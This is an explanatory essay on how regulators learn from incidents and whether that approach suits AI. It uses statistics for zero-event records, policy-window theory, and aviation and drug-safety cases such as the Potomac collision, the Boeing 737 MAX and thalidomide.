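# Learning from incidents as a basis for AI regulation

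## How regulators learn from incidents, and when they can

Regulators learn from incidents by studying events in which a technology caused harm, or nearly did, and then writing or changing rules to prevent a repeat. Safety specialists call all such events incidents, though some laws define the word more narrowly. Much of the regulation of aircraft, cars, nuclear plants and pipelines developed this way. Lupo (2023), in *Risky Artificial Intelligence*, gives two reasons for this. The weak points of complex technologies go unnoticed until something goes wrong, and companies guard the workings of their products as trade secrets, so an accident is sometimes outsiders' first chance to examine them.

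People disagree about whether learning from incidents will also work for artificial intelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, whose harms societies can contain and correct as they appear. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect the decisive failure to kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from it.

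### Five steps from an event to a working rule

For regulators to learn from an incident, someone has to notice it and report it to a body that can act, and investigators have to explain it. Then a regulator or manufacturer has to use the explanation to devise a remedy and check that it works. The Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in US share prices, reached at least the remedy stage. Traders watched it happen, suspicion fell partly on automated high-frequency trading, and new curbs followed, such as circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too far too fast.

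The Knight First Amendment Institute essay also describes a quieter failure that better shows where the process can break. Epic, an American supplier of hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of the model's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so during testing the model had part of the answer, which it would not have on a live ward.

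Regulators can learn from an incident only if someone notices it. When software misses a case of sepsis, the patient gets worse, but patients with sepsis often do anyway, so staff at the bedside have little reason to suspect the software. The fault shows up only when someone compares alerts with outcomes across many patients.

Legal risk can discourage hospitals and software companies from reporting harms, because plaintiffs can use what they write down. A 2026 note from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, makes this point about AI companies, since documenting an incident means documenting the harm that a plaintiff needs to sue for damages. The note cites a March 2026 trial in which a jury found Meta and Google liable over social media addiction, while plaintiffs in roughly two thousand more lawsuits waited for the result. When companies don't report incidents, the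 public record has to come from journalists. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), an analysis of 962 cases in the database, acknowledges that the database has fallen short of the aviation databases that inspired it, because people collect its cases by hand from news stories, which seldom contain the technical detail of what failed.

Lupo describes blaming individuals as a major obstacle to prevention, because it distorts the information people give and draws attention away from how machines, people and organisations interact. In the sepsis case, if the inquiry stopped at blaming a tired doctor for ignoring a warning, nobody would examine the antibiotics variable.

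If the hospital set the alarm to go off more readily without knowing the cause, the alarm would catch more cases but also send more false alerts to doctors who already have too many, and the bad variable would still be there. The fix could still appear to work if the developer simply repeated the original validation, which would give the same good score as before because the old records still contain the same piece of the answer.

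### Frequency, legibility and correctability

How far regulators get in learning from incidents depends a lot on whether the harm is frequent, legible and correctable. A harm is frequent if incidents happen often enough for people to see a pattern and tell whether a remedy has changed it. It is legible if people can notice it and trace it to its cause. It is correctable if the damage is limited and someone can fix the cause in systems already in use.

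These conditions are independent. For example, many gas boilers might leak a little carbon monoxide, causing headaches that pass, and a service visit might fix each leak. The harm would be frequent and correctable but hardly legible, because the headaches feel like flu.

Cheap padlocks that thieves can open with a strip of metal present a different problem. The harm is frequent and legible, since thefts are common and any owner can see how the thief got in, but it is not correctable. The maker can improve next year's model but cannot fix the padlocks already in use, because nobody registers a padlock.

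A harm can meet every condition for learning from incidents except frequency. For example, a worn part might make a lift drop one floor and bruise its passengers. Everybody notices, engineers find the part, and mechanics can replace it in every other lift of the same make. But if such a drop happens only once in decades, five years without another one doesn't show that the replacement worked.

When there have been few accidents, regulators can also learn from near misses and precursors. A near miss is an incident that could have caused serious harm but did not, and a precursor is an event that completes part of the chain leading to a serious accident. Both are more common than serious accidents. But they help only if someone knows enough about the chain to recognise part of it, so learning from them depends on legibility even more than learning from accidents does.

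### How much a clean record is worth

The expected number of events is the rate times the exposure, where exposure is the number of occasions when the harm could have happened, such as miles driven or conversations held. A harm that occurs once in 10,000 trips will happen about 20 times in 200,000 trips.

A record with no events in it is harder to read. Let p be the chance of the event on each trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without an event is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. So look for the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

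(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If an event has not occurred in n trials, 3/n approximates the 95% upper bound on its rate. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, credit the approximation to the statistician Hanley and recommend it for n above 30, although even at n = 20 it gives 15%, close to the exact 14%. They were writing for surgeons, who had begun to report series of keyhole operations with no deaths. In the published series they examined, no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel, but the upper bounds still ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100.

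If a company tests a delivery robot on 1,000 trips and injures nobody, the upper bound on the injury rate is 3/1,000, or 0.3% per trip. Applied to 200,000 planned trips a year, that bound gives up to 600 injuries. The same test is also compatible with no injuries, so 600 is not a forecast. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn against this step in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, because a bound chosen out of caution can backfire in later calculations. They recommend starting from what people already know about the risk and carrying the whole range of uncertainty through the calculations.

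Suppose the true rate is one injury in 10,000 trips. The test had about a 90% chance of coming out clean, so it was unlikely to reveal the problem. In a year of service, the robots will cause about 20 injuries, which will reveal it. Once the company has fixed the fault, 30,000 trips without an injury are enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the rate has fallen below its old level, and the robots make that many trips in eight weeks.

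If the true rate were instead one in 10 million and each event were a catastrophe, a company with the same traffic would expect one every fifty years. Checking a remedy in the same way would take 150 years.

The independence assumption matters too. A thousand trips in dry weather are poor evidence of how the robots will perform on ice, and if they all run the same software, the same fault may appear in all of them on the first icy morning.

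### Rules before harm and rules after harm

Regulators can act before or after an incident. *Ex ante* rules are requirements that a product must meet before people use it, such as testing or approval. *Ex post* measures are responses to harm that has occurred, such as a recall, a damages award or a new standard. The distinction becomes less clear over time, because a standard that regulators write after one accident applies to the next product before anyone uses it. Marchant and Stevens (2017), in *Resilience*, divide the options into four types.

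| Approach | When it acts | What it involves | Example from Marchant and Stevens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis | Before harm | Estimating the risk from the available science, then reducing it to an acceptable level | A new chemical |
| Precaution | Before harm | Holding a technology back until its proponents have shown it to be safe | Genetic modification of a flu virus |
| Liability | After harm | Making whoever caused the harm pay for it | A self-driving car accident |
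| Resilience | After harm, with preparation beforehand | Detecting harm early, limiting it and recovering from it | Artificial intelligence |

They want regulators to mix the four approaches, because each has weaknesses that the others can partly cover. Risk analysis fills gaps in the data with assumptions, which can affect the result more than the data do. For example, estimates of the risk from dioxins and furans, two families of toxic chemicals, have differed 1,600-fold on the same experimental evidence. Precaution avoids this false confidence, but its supporters have mostly declined to define how much evidence of danger should trigger it or how much evidence of safety should lift it. It also tends to leave out what people lose when a useful technology never arrives.

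Liability doesn't depend on forecasts, since courts deal with harm that has already happened, but it does require that the harm can be traced to its cause. Marchant and Stevens imagine someone whose lungs are damaged by carbon nanotubes, microscopic fibres that many manufacturers put into their products. The victim would struggle to show whose nanotubes caused the damage. There were no studies of exposed people, and the few animal studies gave mixed results. The damage might also take decades to appear, by which time the manufacturer could be out of business and the deadline for suing could have passed. Even if the victim wins, compensation may come too late to help. Hundreds of thousands of workers developed mesothelioma, a cancer, from asbestos, and Marchant and Stevens conclude that prevention would have been far better than the compensation that courts awarded.

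Resilience is the closest of the four to the five-step process. An everyday example is a software company that releases a test version it knows has bugs, asks users to report them, and fixes what they find. This works well for software that meets all three conditions, because its bugs are common, visible and cheap to repair.

Marchant and Stevens classify AI under resilience because, in 2017, they saw the danger of a superintelligence destroying humanity as "diffuse and distant". They concede that the case for precautionary rules is much stronger when the likely risks are serious and irreversible. Their classification therefore depends on how remote they judged the worst dangers to be, and someone who judged them less remote could keep the framework but move AI to another row of the table.

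### Why a disaster does not always produce a law

Even when investigators understand a disaster and know what would prevent the next one, the law may not change. The standard explanation comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who published a study in 1984 of how the US federal government takes up new issues. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) sets out his argument that policymaking involves three separate streams, each moving at its own speed, rather than a sequence in which officials identify a problem, experts design solutions and politicians pick the best one.

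Attention to problems changes fastest, often shifting abruptly from one issue to another. Even a major event may be forgotten unless it confirms a worry that people already had. Solutions take much longer to develop. Researchers, officials and interest groups pass a proposal around for years, trimming it until it looks technically feasible, affordable and acceptable to the people who would have to support it. Political conditions change separately, with elections and shifts in public mood, and determine whether those in power have a motive to act.

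A law becomes possible in the short period when a recognised problem, a ready solution and political will coincide, which Kingdon called a policy window. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Brookings, 2026) notes that a crisis or accident can open one. Policy entrepreneurs, people who push a favoured solution and look for a problem to attach it to, can also open one. Most windows close before anyone has used them, mainly because attention fades faster than laws can be drafted. An official who starts drafting the day after a disaster will probably finish too late, so experienced advocates keep their proposals ready and wait for a window.

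Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, tested the simpler idea that enough damage forces reform. They compared the floods, storms and other natural disasters that hit 85 countries from 2007 to 2011 with changes in disaster policy over the following four years. Governments had scored their own progress from 1 to 5 on 22 activities, and 63 countries reported improvement. But countries that had more frequent or more severe disasters than their own long-term average did not report more improvement than the rest, and if anything reported slightly less. Chile and Japan, for example, are both rich and both suffered heavily by their own past standards, but Chile's average score rose by 0.85 while Japan's barely changed.

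This result is uncertain because governments rated their own work, and the researchers checked the ratings in only two countries. Governments might also rate themselves more harshly after a disaster, which would hide some real reform. And a flood has no manufacturer to regulate, so the finding may not apply to cars or software. It is still evidence against expecting a bad enough event to produce a law by itself.

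A weakness of Kingdon's account is that it is much harder to predict that its three streams are about to meet than to find, after a law has passed, that they did. Cairney and Zahariadis ask whether its terms are precise enough to measure, or whether it remains a flexible metaphor.

Some remedies need no new law. Marchant and Stevens count product recalls, monitoring of products already on the market and emergency authority among the tools of resilience. An agency that already has such powers can act on an incident while legislators are still debating it or after they have lost interest. But legislators must first grant those powers, which also requires a period when they are willing to act.

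## Aviation: crash investigation and near-miss reporting

Congress has given two separate agencies the powers needed to learn from US aviation accidents. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the safety rules, certifies aircraft and runs air traffic control. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes but cannot make rules. Some proposals for an AI investigation board would copy this division.

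### How a crash investigation works

A regulator that investigates a crash may have to judge its own decisions. The FAA approves aircraft, licenses pilots and employs most controllers, so its mistakes in any of these roles could cause a crash. Congress therefore separated the NTSB completely from the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent, in 1975. Federal law also keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, which weakens one reason for companies to stay silent after a failure.

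Investigators collect wreckage, radar tracks, maintenance files and interviews, but they often depend most on two onboard recorders. One stores measurements such as altitude and speed, and the other stores cockpit sound, including radio calls.

The collision over the Potomac River on 29 January 2025 shows why the second recorder matters. An American Airlines regional jet, about to land at Washington's Reagan National Airport, hit a US Army Black Hawk helicopter, and all 67 people on the two aircraft died. Less than 20 seconds before the impact, the controller told the helicopter crew to pass behind the jet. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, the board chair's testimony to the Senate (Homendy, 2026), reports that someone in the helicopter was pressing a microphone button for 0.8 seconds at that moment, which blocked the words "pass behind that". The controller could truthfully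 have said in an interview afterwards that he gave the instruction, so investigators needed the helicopter's own recorder to learn that the crew never heard it in full.

At the end of an investigation, the board's members vote on a "probable cause", which can include several causes and need not start with the last person to make a mistake. For the Potomac collision, NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* first lists the FAA's placement of a helicopter route close to a runway approach and its failure to act on warnings about it, then the helicopter crew's failure to stay clear of the jet. The order matters for prevention because a new crew on the same route would have faced the same danger.

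The board then issues non-binding recommendations. The FAA must reply to those addressed to it but can reject them. After two sightseeing planes collided in Alaska in 2019, the board asked the FAA to require more operators to carry ADS-B. ADS-B Out broadcasts an aircraft's position about once a second, and ADS-B In lets pilots receive broadcasts from other aircraft. US rules already required ADS-B Out in busy airspace but did not require ADS-B In. In November 2024, about two months before the Potomac collision, the FAA answered that it would "not pursue additional ADS-B operator requirements at this time".

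The FAA sometimes acts quickly. On 11 March 2025, during the investigation, the board urgently asked it to close part of the helicopter route whenever certain runways were in use. Three days later the FAA removed that part of the route from its charts altogether. This required no new equipment or vote in Congress, whereas fitting ADS-B In to thousands of aircraft would cost their owners money. Because the investigator is separate, it can recommend the safest course without having to justify the cost, but others decide whether to act on its recommendations.

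### TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974 a Trans World Airlines Boeing 727 with 92 people on board was descending through cloud towards Dulles Airport, west of Washington. It was 44 miles out when the controller cleared it for an approach to runway 12. According to the FAA's *Boeing 727-231*, the captain said, "Eighteen hundred is the bottom," meaning 1,800 feet, and the first officer said to start down. The minimum safe altitude on that part of the route was 3,400 feet.

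The captain noticed the figure of 3,400 on his chart, but he and his crew talked it over and decided that the controller's clearance allowed them to go lower. The plane flew into the western slope of Mount Weather, 25 nautical miles from Dulles, killing everyone on board. Werfelman (2024), writing for the Flight Safety Foundation, reports that the altimeter gave two warnings six seconds apart that the ground was 100 feet below. The second came immediately before the crash.

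The crew took "cleared for the approach" to mean that they could safely descend to the approach altitude, while controllers thought the pilot was still responsible for choosing a safe altitude. The chart made this misunderstanding more likely because its side view of the approach did not properly show the higher minimum altitude further out. The majority of the NTSB's members blamed the crew's decision to descend, while two members put more weight on air traffic control. But the majority also listed the FAA's slowness to act as a contributing factor, because the agency had known for several years that people were misreading the phrase.

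About six weeks before the crash, a United Airlines crew received the same clearance for the same runway and also descended to 1,800 feet too early. They narrowly missed the mountain, according to NASA ASRS's newsletter. United learned what had happened through its anonymous safety programme for staff. It then sent its own crews a notice to stop them making the same mistake, according to the NTSB account quoted in US Deadly Events' *1974 — Dec 1, TWA Flight 514 Flies into Mt. Weather, VA*.

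The warning did not reach TWA. United's staff had noticed, reported and explained the near miss and devised a remedy within a few weeks. TWA's pilots flew to the same airport using the same charts, but no system existed for passing the lesson from one airline to another.

The FAA responded quickly to the crash, ordering airlines before the end of December 1974 to fit ground proximity warning systems, which sound an alarm when an aircraft gets too close to terrain. It could move that fast because the device already existed, which fits Kingdon's argument that a law or rule is most likely when a solution is ready before the problem gets attention. The FAA also changed its rules so that pilots in the same situation must hold their last assigned altitude until they reach a published part of the route.

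### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

The other lesson was that airlines needed somewhere to share near misses. The FAA opened a reporting programme in 1975 and promised not to punish people for what they disclosed, but many pilots were reluctant to report to an agency that could suspend their licences. So the FAA asked NASA, which researches aviation safety but does not regulate it, to receive the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began operating in April 1976. Some people have since proposed a similar confidential system for reporting AI incidents.

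Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can file reports. A NASA analyst, usually with a long career in aviation, reads each one and may phone the reporter for details. NASA then removes names and anything else that would identify those involved. It date-stamps the part of the form with the reporter's name, returns it to the reporter and keeps no copy, so it cannot later tell the FAA who sent a particular report.

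FAA regulations bar the agency from using an ASRS report to punish anyone. But a pilot who strays into the wrong airspace may also show up on radar, and the FAA can use that. In such a case it may still record a violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if the pilot meets these conditions:

- The pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it.
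- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

NASA's confidential reporting programme does not cover accidents or crimes. If someone reports one, NASA leaves the names in and passes the report to the authorities. A pilot therefore cannot gain protection for a crash by reporting it to NASA, and investigators still have access to the people involved. The programme is for near misses, which investigators would often not hear about otherwise.

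The ten-day limit gives people a reason to report before they know whether anyone else has noticed. It also affects which events they report. A pilot has more to gain from describing a missed altitude, which could lead to a penalty, than from describing a badly lit taxiway. This is one reason nobody can calculate an accident rate from ASRS reports. Ten reports about one runway might mean it is dangerous or that its users are conscientious. Homendy says that voluntary reports in general depend on people's judgement and are unlikely to capture every event.

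The reports can reveal a hazard and how it arises. When NASA finds one, it sends an alert to whoever can fix it, but like the NTSB, it cannot order anyone to respond. Its newsletter lists alerts about a failing autopilot part on the Boeing 747 and confusing taxiway signs at an airport in Louisiana. NASA was publishing selected alerts, with the responses to them, as early as 1977.

### How much safer flying has become

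The FAA reports that the fatality risk in US commercial aviation fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. This is the best-known figure for what this kind of learning has achieved, and it comes from the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a group of US airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies. CAST began work in the late 1990s, after two crashes in 1996 killed 340 people and a White House commission called for an 80% cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years.

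CAST's teams reviewed past accidents by type, such as loss of control or flying into terrain, and listed everything that had gone wrong in each. They then scored possible remedies on how much of the past risk each would have removed and how practical it was. CAST's members agreed on a list of the best remedies and mostly adopted them without waiting for new rules. CAST measures fatality risk by adding up the share of people on board who died in each accident and dividing the total by the number of flights.

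A single crash can change this measure sharply, because US airlines by then had very few fatal crashes. If the period had ended in 2009 instead of 2008, it would have included the crash of a regional airliner near Buffalo that killed 50 people. But the improvement lasted. After Buffalo, no US airline accident killed more than one passenger until the Potomac collision almost sixteen years later.

The risk of flying has fallen worldwide for decades, which makes luck a less likely explanation. *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (Barnett and Reig Torra, 2024) estimates a passenger's risk of dying on a commercial flight by dividing deaths by boardings. The risk fell by a factor of about 39, from one in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Accidents of all kinds have also become rarer, falling from one for every 456,000 flights in 2011–2015 to one for every 810,000 in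 2020–2024, according to the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body.

It is much less certain how much of this comes from learning from incidents. The FAA credits the 83% fall to CAST's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities", and there was no similar group of airlines without CAST to compare against. Jet engines fail far less often than the piston engines they replaced, and airlines would have wanted them for their speed and running costs even if there had been no crashes.

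Some of the safety progress that people credit to better technology and training was a response to accidents. The US expanded radar coverage after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Airlines began teaching crews to challenge a captain's mistakes partly because of crashes like one in Portland in 1978, when a plane ran out of fuel while the captain was preoccupied with its landing gear.

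The most convincing evidence comes from particular kinds of crash. Since the 1970s it has become rare for a US airliner in working order to fly into a mountain, as TWA 514 did, and the remedies were designed to prevent exactly that. But airlines installed cockpit alarms at about the same time as controllers received their own low-altitude warnings and the FAA clarified its rules, so nobody can say how much each change contributed. The industry seems to have learned from accidents which problems to work on, but the figures are not enough to estimate what percentage of the safety improvement came from doing so.

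### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators can also correct a fault in aircraft already in service. The FAA does this with airworthiness directives, orders that every US operator of a model must follow, and regulators abroad usually copy them. The FAA knew about the fault in the Boeing 737 MAX but did not do enough to correct it.

On 28 October 2018 a 737 MAX operated by the Indonesian airline Lion Air took off from Bali with a faulty sensor. The sensor sent the flight computer false readings that the nose was too high, and software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The crew switched off the motor that MCAS was using and flew on to Jakarta, but their written report left out some of the most important symptoms, including a stall warning that had shaken the captain's controls throughout the flight. Mechanics worked on what they took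 to be a lesser fault. On its next flight, the following morning, the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people.

This near miss happened less than a day before the crash, and its warning was lost because the report was incomplete. Within days of the crash, data from the flight recorder pointed to the sensor. On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive telling pilots how to recognise the problem and switch off the motor. Boeing started to rewrite the software.

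On 3 December the FAA estimated that MCAS, if not fixed, could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The public learned of the estimate a year later, when a US House committee released it. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying because it expected the directive to limit the risk until the new software was ready. On 10 March 2019 a 737 MAX of Ethiopian Airlines crashed after a similar sensor failure, killing 157 people. China and many other countries grounded the model before the FAA did on 13 March.

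The FAA's decision to wait is easier to understand given the fleet size and time span behind the estimate. The analysis assumed an eventual fleet of about 4,800 aircraft, so 15 crashes meant one for every 320 aircraft over their whole service lives. Fewer than 400 were flying at the time, so a second crash within a few months was unlikely by this estimate, even without the directive. The second crash came in just over four months, so the estimate was probably much too low.

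The FAA had also not established that its temporary remedy would work. The Ethiopian crew did switch off the motor, but at their speed they could not move the tail surface by hand, and they later switched the motor back on. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing had not properly considered how pilots would respond to several alarms at once. In November 2020 the FAA ordered changes, including making MCAS compare two sensors, and cleared the model to fly again. The following month, Congress tightened the law on certifying aircraft.

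### Close encounters near Reagan Airport

Regulators had only months between the first 737 MAX crash and the second, but more than eleven years between a serious near miss at Reagan Airport and the collision there.

In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided close to the site of the 2025 collision. Afterward, a helicopter working group of controllers at the airport's tower proposed moving or eliminating the stretch of helicopter route beside the airport. Senior FAA managers rejected the idea and, Homendy reports, never told the group's members why. The group also asked for helicopter charts to mark "hotspots" where collisions were most likely. The FAA refused because it used that term for places on the ground, such as runway crossings.

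A helicopter on the route, flying along the river's eastern shore at the maximum permitted height of 200 feet, would have passed only about 75 feet below a jet on its normal path to runway 33. Some Army pilots believed that staying under 200 feet kept them clear of airliners, but the FAA had not designed the route to separate them. On the night of the collision the helicopter was at about 278 feet.

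The NTSB found evidence of the danger in several sets of data that the FAA already had:

| Source | Period | What it recorded |
|---|---|---|
| FAA risk-detection system | October 2021 – December 2024 | An average of 390 encounters a month within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically |
| Radar data for two helicopter routes | January 2018 – February 2025 | 4,067 encounters within 1,000 feet, including 348 within 500 feet |
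| Reports by airline pilots | February 2020 – October 2024 | 85 reports describing close calls between helicopters and airplanes |

These counts measure different things, and most of the encounters were not near misses in the ordinary sense. At Reagan Airport, controllers routinely let helicopter pilots pass airliners by sight, so many of the aircraft within a mile of each other were following instructions. This practice also made the danger harder to see, because each time a pilot kept clear, controllers could more easily assume that the next one would.

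Three years without a collision could not show that the route was safe, and should have given little comfort. An average of 390 encounters a month for 39 months gives about 15,200 encounters, none of which ended in a collision. By the 3/n rule, the upper bound on the collision rate is about one in 5,100 encounters, or one every 13 months at that traffic level. The airport's longer history would lower this bound, and the encounters were not independent trials, but neither point changes the conclusion about the three-year record.

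The FAA's risk-detection system had also produced 874 automated reports for the area around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Staff reviewed them mainly for rule violations and classed none as a near midair collision. The FAA had no agreed definition of when two aircraft were too close, so the classification depended on the reviewer. The NTSB has since recommended that the FAA define a close encounter objectively and publish a database of them.

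Others who could have acted did not have the data. The jet's operator, PSA Airlines, reviewed its own pilots' reports but had no access to the FAA's measurements. The Army did not monitor flight data from its helicopters, and its brigade safety manager said nobody had reported a near collision in the area. Helicopter pilots often did not know they had set off a collision alarm in an airliner's cockpit. When one helicopter operator found out, it changed its procedures. In 1974, United's notice did not reach TWA. Fifty years later, some warnings were still not reaching the people who needed them, even though the industry had built several systems for sharing them.

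### What Congress has done since the collision

Besides closing the route, the FAA stopped controllers near the airport from relying only on pilots to see and avoid each other, as KSL's *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* reports. It suspended Army training flights in the area in May 2025, after a Black Hawk came too close to the airport and two airliners had to abandon their landings.

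Requiring ADS-B In has taken longer, although the NTSB has recommended it since 2008, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* (2026). A simulation by the board suggests that it would have first alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision. Their actual system alerted them about 20 seconds before, and did not announce where the helicopter was. Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026) quotes Senator Ted Cruz as saying that the technology would have saved all 67 lives. The board was more cautious, finding that the crew could have acted earlier with it.

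The Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act in December 2025. It would require aircraft that already need ADS-B Out to have ADS-B In by the end of 2031, and would narrow the exemptions that let military aircraft fly without broadcasting their position. The Pentagon withdrew its support the day before the House voted in February 2026, citing costs and security risks. The bill received 264 votes to 133, one short of the two-thirds that the fast-track procedure required.

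In April the House passed its own bill, the ALERT Act, by 396 to 10. Its supporters said it covered all 50 of the NTSB's recommendations, while the ROTOR Act dealt with only one of the major ones. According to AVweb's *Pilot Union, NTSB Chair Push Back on House ALERT Act*, an earlier version of the House bill left more of the detail to negotiations with industry than the ROTOR Act did, and allowed alternatives such as portable receivers. The NTSB objected to that version because it did not fully adopt the recommendation on ADS-B In.

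On 17 November 2026, leaders of the House and Senate transportation committees announced an agreement in principle to require ADS-B In on civil aircraft (Walsh, 2026, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*). The provisions for military aircraft were still unfinished in early December, according to AVweb's *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights Near DCA*. The Army had put off plans to restart training flights near DCA that month and was aiming for January.

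FAA administrator Bryan Bedford said in July that the agency could move ahead on ADS-B without Congress but would prefer direction from lawmakers (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*, Reuters). If Congress passes neither bill before its term ends in early January 2027, both will lapse and lawmakers will have to start again.

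## Thalidomide: how a drug disaster led to approval before sale

Congress can act faster after a disaster than it has since the Potomac collision. In the autumn of 1937, a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans, many of them children. By the following June, Congress had passed a law requiring companies to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe before selling it. That law later helped keep thalidomide, a sedative that harmed unborn children, off the American market.

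### Elixir Sulfanilamide

Sulfanilamide was an early antibacterial drug that doctors had used safely as a tablet and a powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers in the South wanted a liquid version. As Ballentine (1981) recounts in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, the company's chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell, but nobody tested whether it was toxic, and the law did not require such a test.

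The first shipments went out in early September. On 11 October the American Medical Association heard from doctors in Tulsa about several deaths. The association identified the poison in its laboratory and warned the public through newspapers and radio. The FDA learned of the deaths on 14 October and assigned almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to find the remaining bottles. Massengill had made 240 gallons, and the searchers recovered all but about six gallons, which caused all the deaths.

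The harm was easy to trace, because the victims had all taken the same new product and their kidneys failed soon afterwards. Some doctors still hid what had happened. One in South Carolina told an inspector that none of his patients had died, although four had.

The FDA had the legal power to seize the medicine only because Massengill had called it an "elixir". The word implied that the medicine contained alcohol, which it did not, so the agency could charge the company with misbranding. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA could not have seized it.

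According to the FDA, a bill to replace the 1906 drug law had been stalled in Congress for five years. The deaths ended the delay, as Kingdon's account of ready solutions would predict, and legislators strengthened the bill's section on new drugs. President Roosevelt signed it on 25 June 1938. Companies now had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, and could start selling it if the agency did not object within 60 days. This rule would probably have stopped the elixir, since a few simple animal tests would have shown that it was lethal.

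### Thalidomide in Europe and the United States

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in October 1957. It was a sedative, but doctors soon found that it also relieved morning sickness. Companies sold it in 46 countries and advertised it as completely safe (Vargesson, 2015, *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*).

In December 1960 a British doctor, Leslie Florence, published the first warning about thalidomide, which was unrelated to pregnancy. The letter, in the *British Medical Journal*, described patients who had taken the drug for between eight months and two years. They had tingling in their feet and then their hands, and the symptoms eased when they stopped taking it.

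*Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* reports that the first isolated case of a birth defect after exposure to thalidomide occurred in 1956, before the drug went on general sale. But according to *Teratology*, the German scientist Wiedemann published the first warning about an increase in limb defects only in September 1961. The doctors Widukind Lenz in Germany and William McBride in Australia then separately identified thalidomide as the cause. Grünenthal withdrew the drug in late November 1961, and it was off the market in most other countries by the end of 1962.

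More than 10,000 children were born with thalidomide injuries. The true number will probably never be known, because many affected pregnancies ended in miscarriage or stillbirth. Of the babies born with severe injuries, as many as 40% died in infancy.

Even this very unusual injury took four years to recognise. Thalidomide harmed an embryo only if the mother took it between about 20 and 36 days after fertilisation. Many women who took it at other times had healthy babies, and the mothers of injured babies had taken it about eight months before the birth.

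In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company asked the FDA for permission to sell thalidomide in the United States as Kevadon. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer reviewing the application, thought its safety evidence was too weak. Merrell could have started selling the drug if she had done nothing for 60 days, so she kept returning the application as incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period.

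Kelsey was worried about possible effects in pregnancy and about the reports of nerve damage. The 1938 law let her hold thalidomide back, but the reports of nerve damage came from countries where people were already taking it. If every country had held the drug back at the same time, she would not have had those reports.

Some Americans received thalidomide anyway. The 1938 law left drug trials almost unsupervised, so Merrell could send more than 2.5 million tablets to about 1,200 doctors. Seidman (1977), in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, reports that about 20,000 patients received the tablets, including at least 624 pregnant women, and that doctors did not have to tell anyone the drug was experimental. He counts ten affected babies whose mothers took tablets supplied in the United States. FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* puts the American total at 17,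 probably because it includes babies whose mothers got the drug abroad.

### What Congress changed in 1962

Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959 because he thought patients were paying too much for drugs and companies were exaggerating what those drugs could do, not because of birth defects. The economist Sam Peltzman doubts that Congress would have passed Kefauver's proposals without thalidomide. Peltzman became one of the best-known critics of the resulting law with *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973).

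After the news from Europe, Kefauver added provisions that the FDA had drafted to prevent a similar disaster. Both houses of Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments unanimously, and President Kennedy signed them on 10 October 1962, less than eleven months after Grünenthal withdrew the drug.

The main new requirement was that companies prove a drug effective, using "adequate and well-controlled" clinical studies. This addressed Kefauver's original complaint about exaggerated claims, but it would not have stopped thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative and against nausea.

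Other provisions addressed what had gone wrong more directly. A company now needed the FDA's approval to sell a drug, and could no longer start selling it because the agency had missed a deadline. The company also had to submit its plans for human trials to the FDA, which could stop the trials, and obtain participants' informed consent. After a drug went on sale, the company had to report serious side effects.

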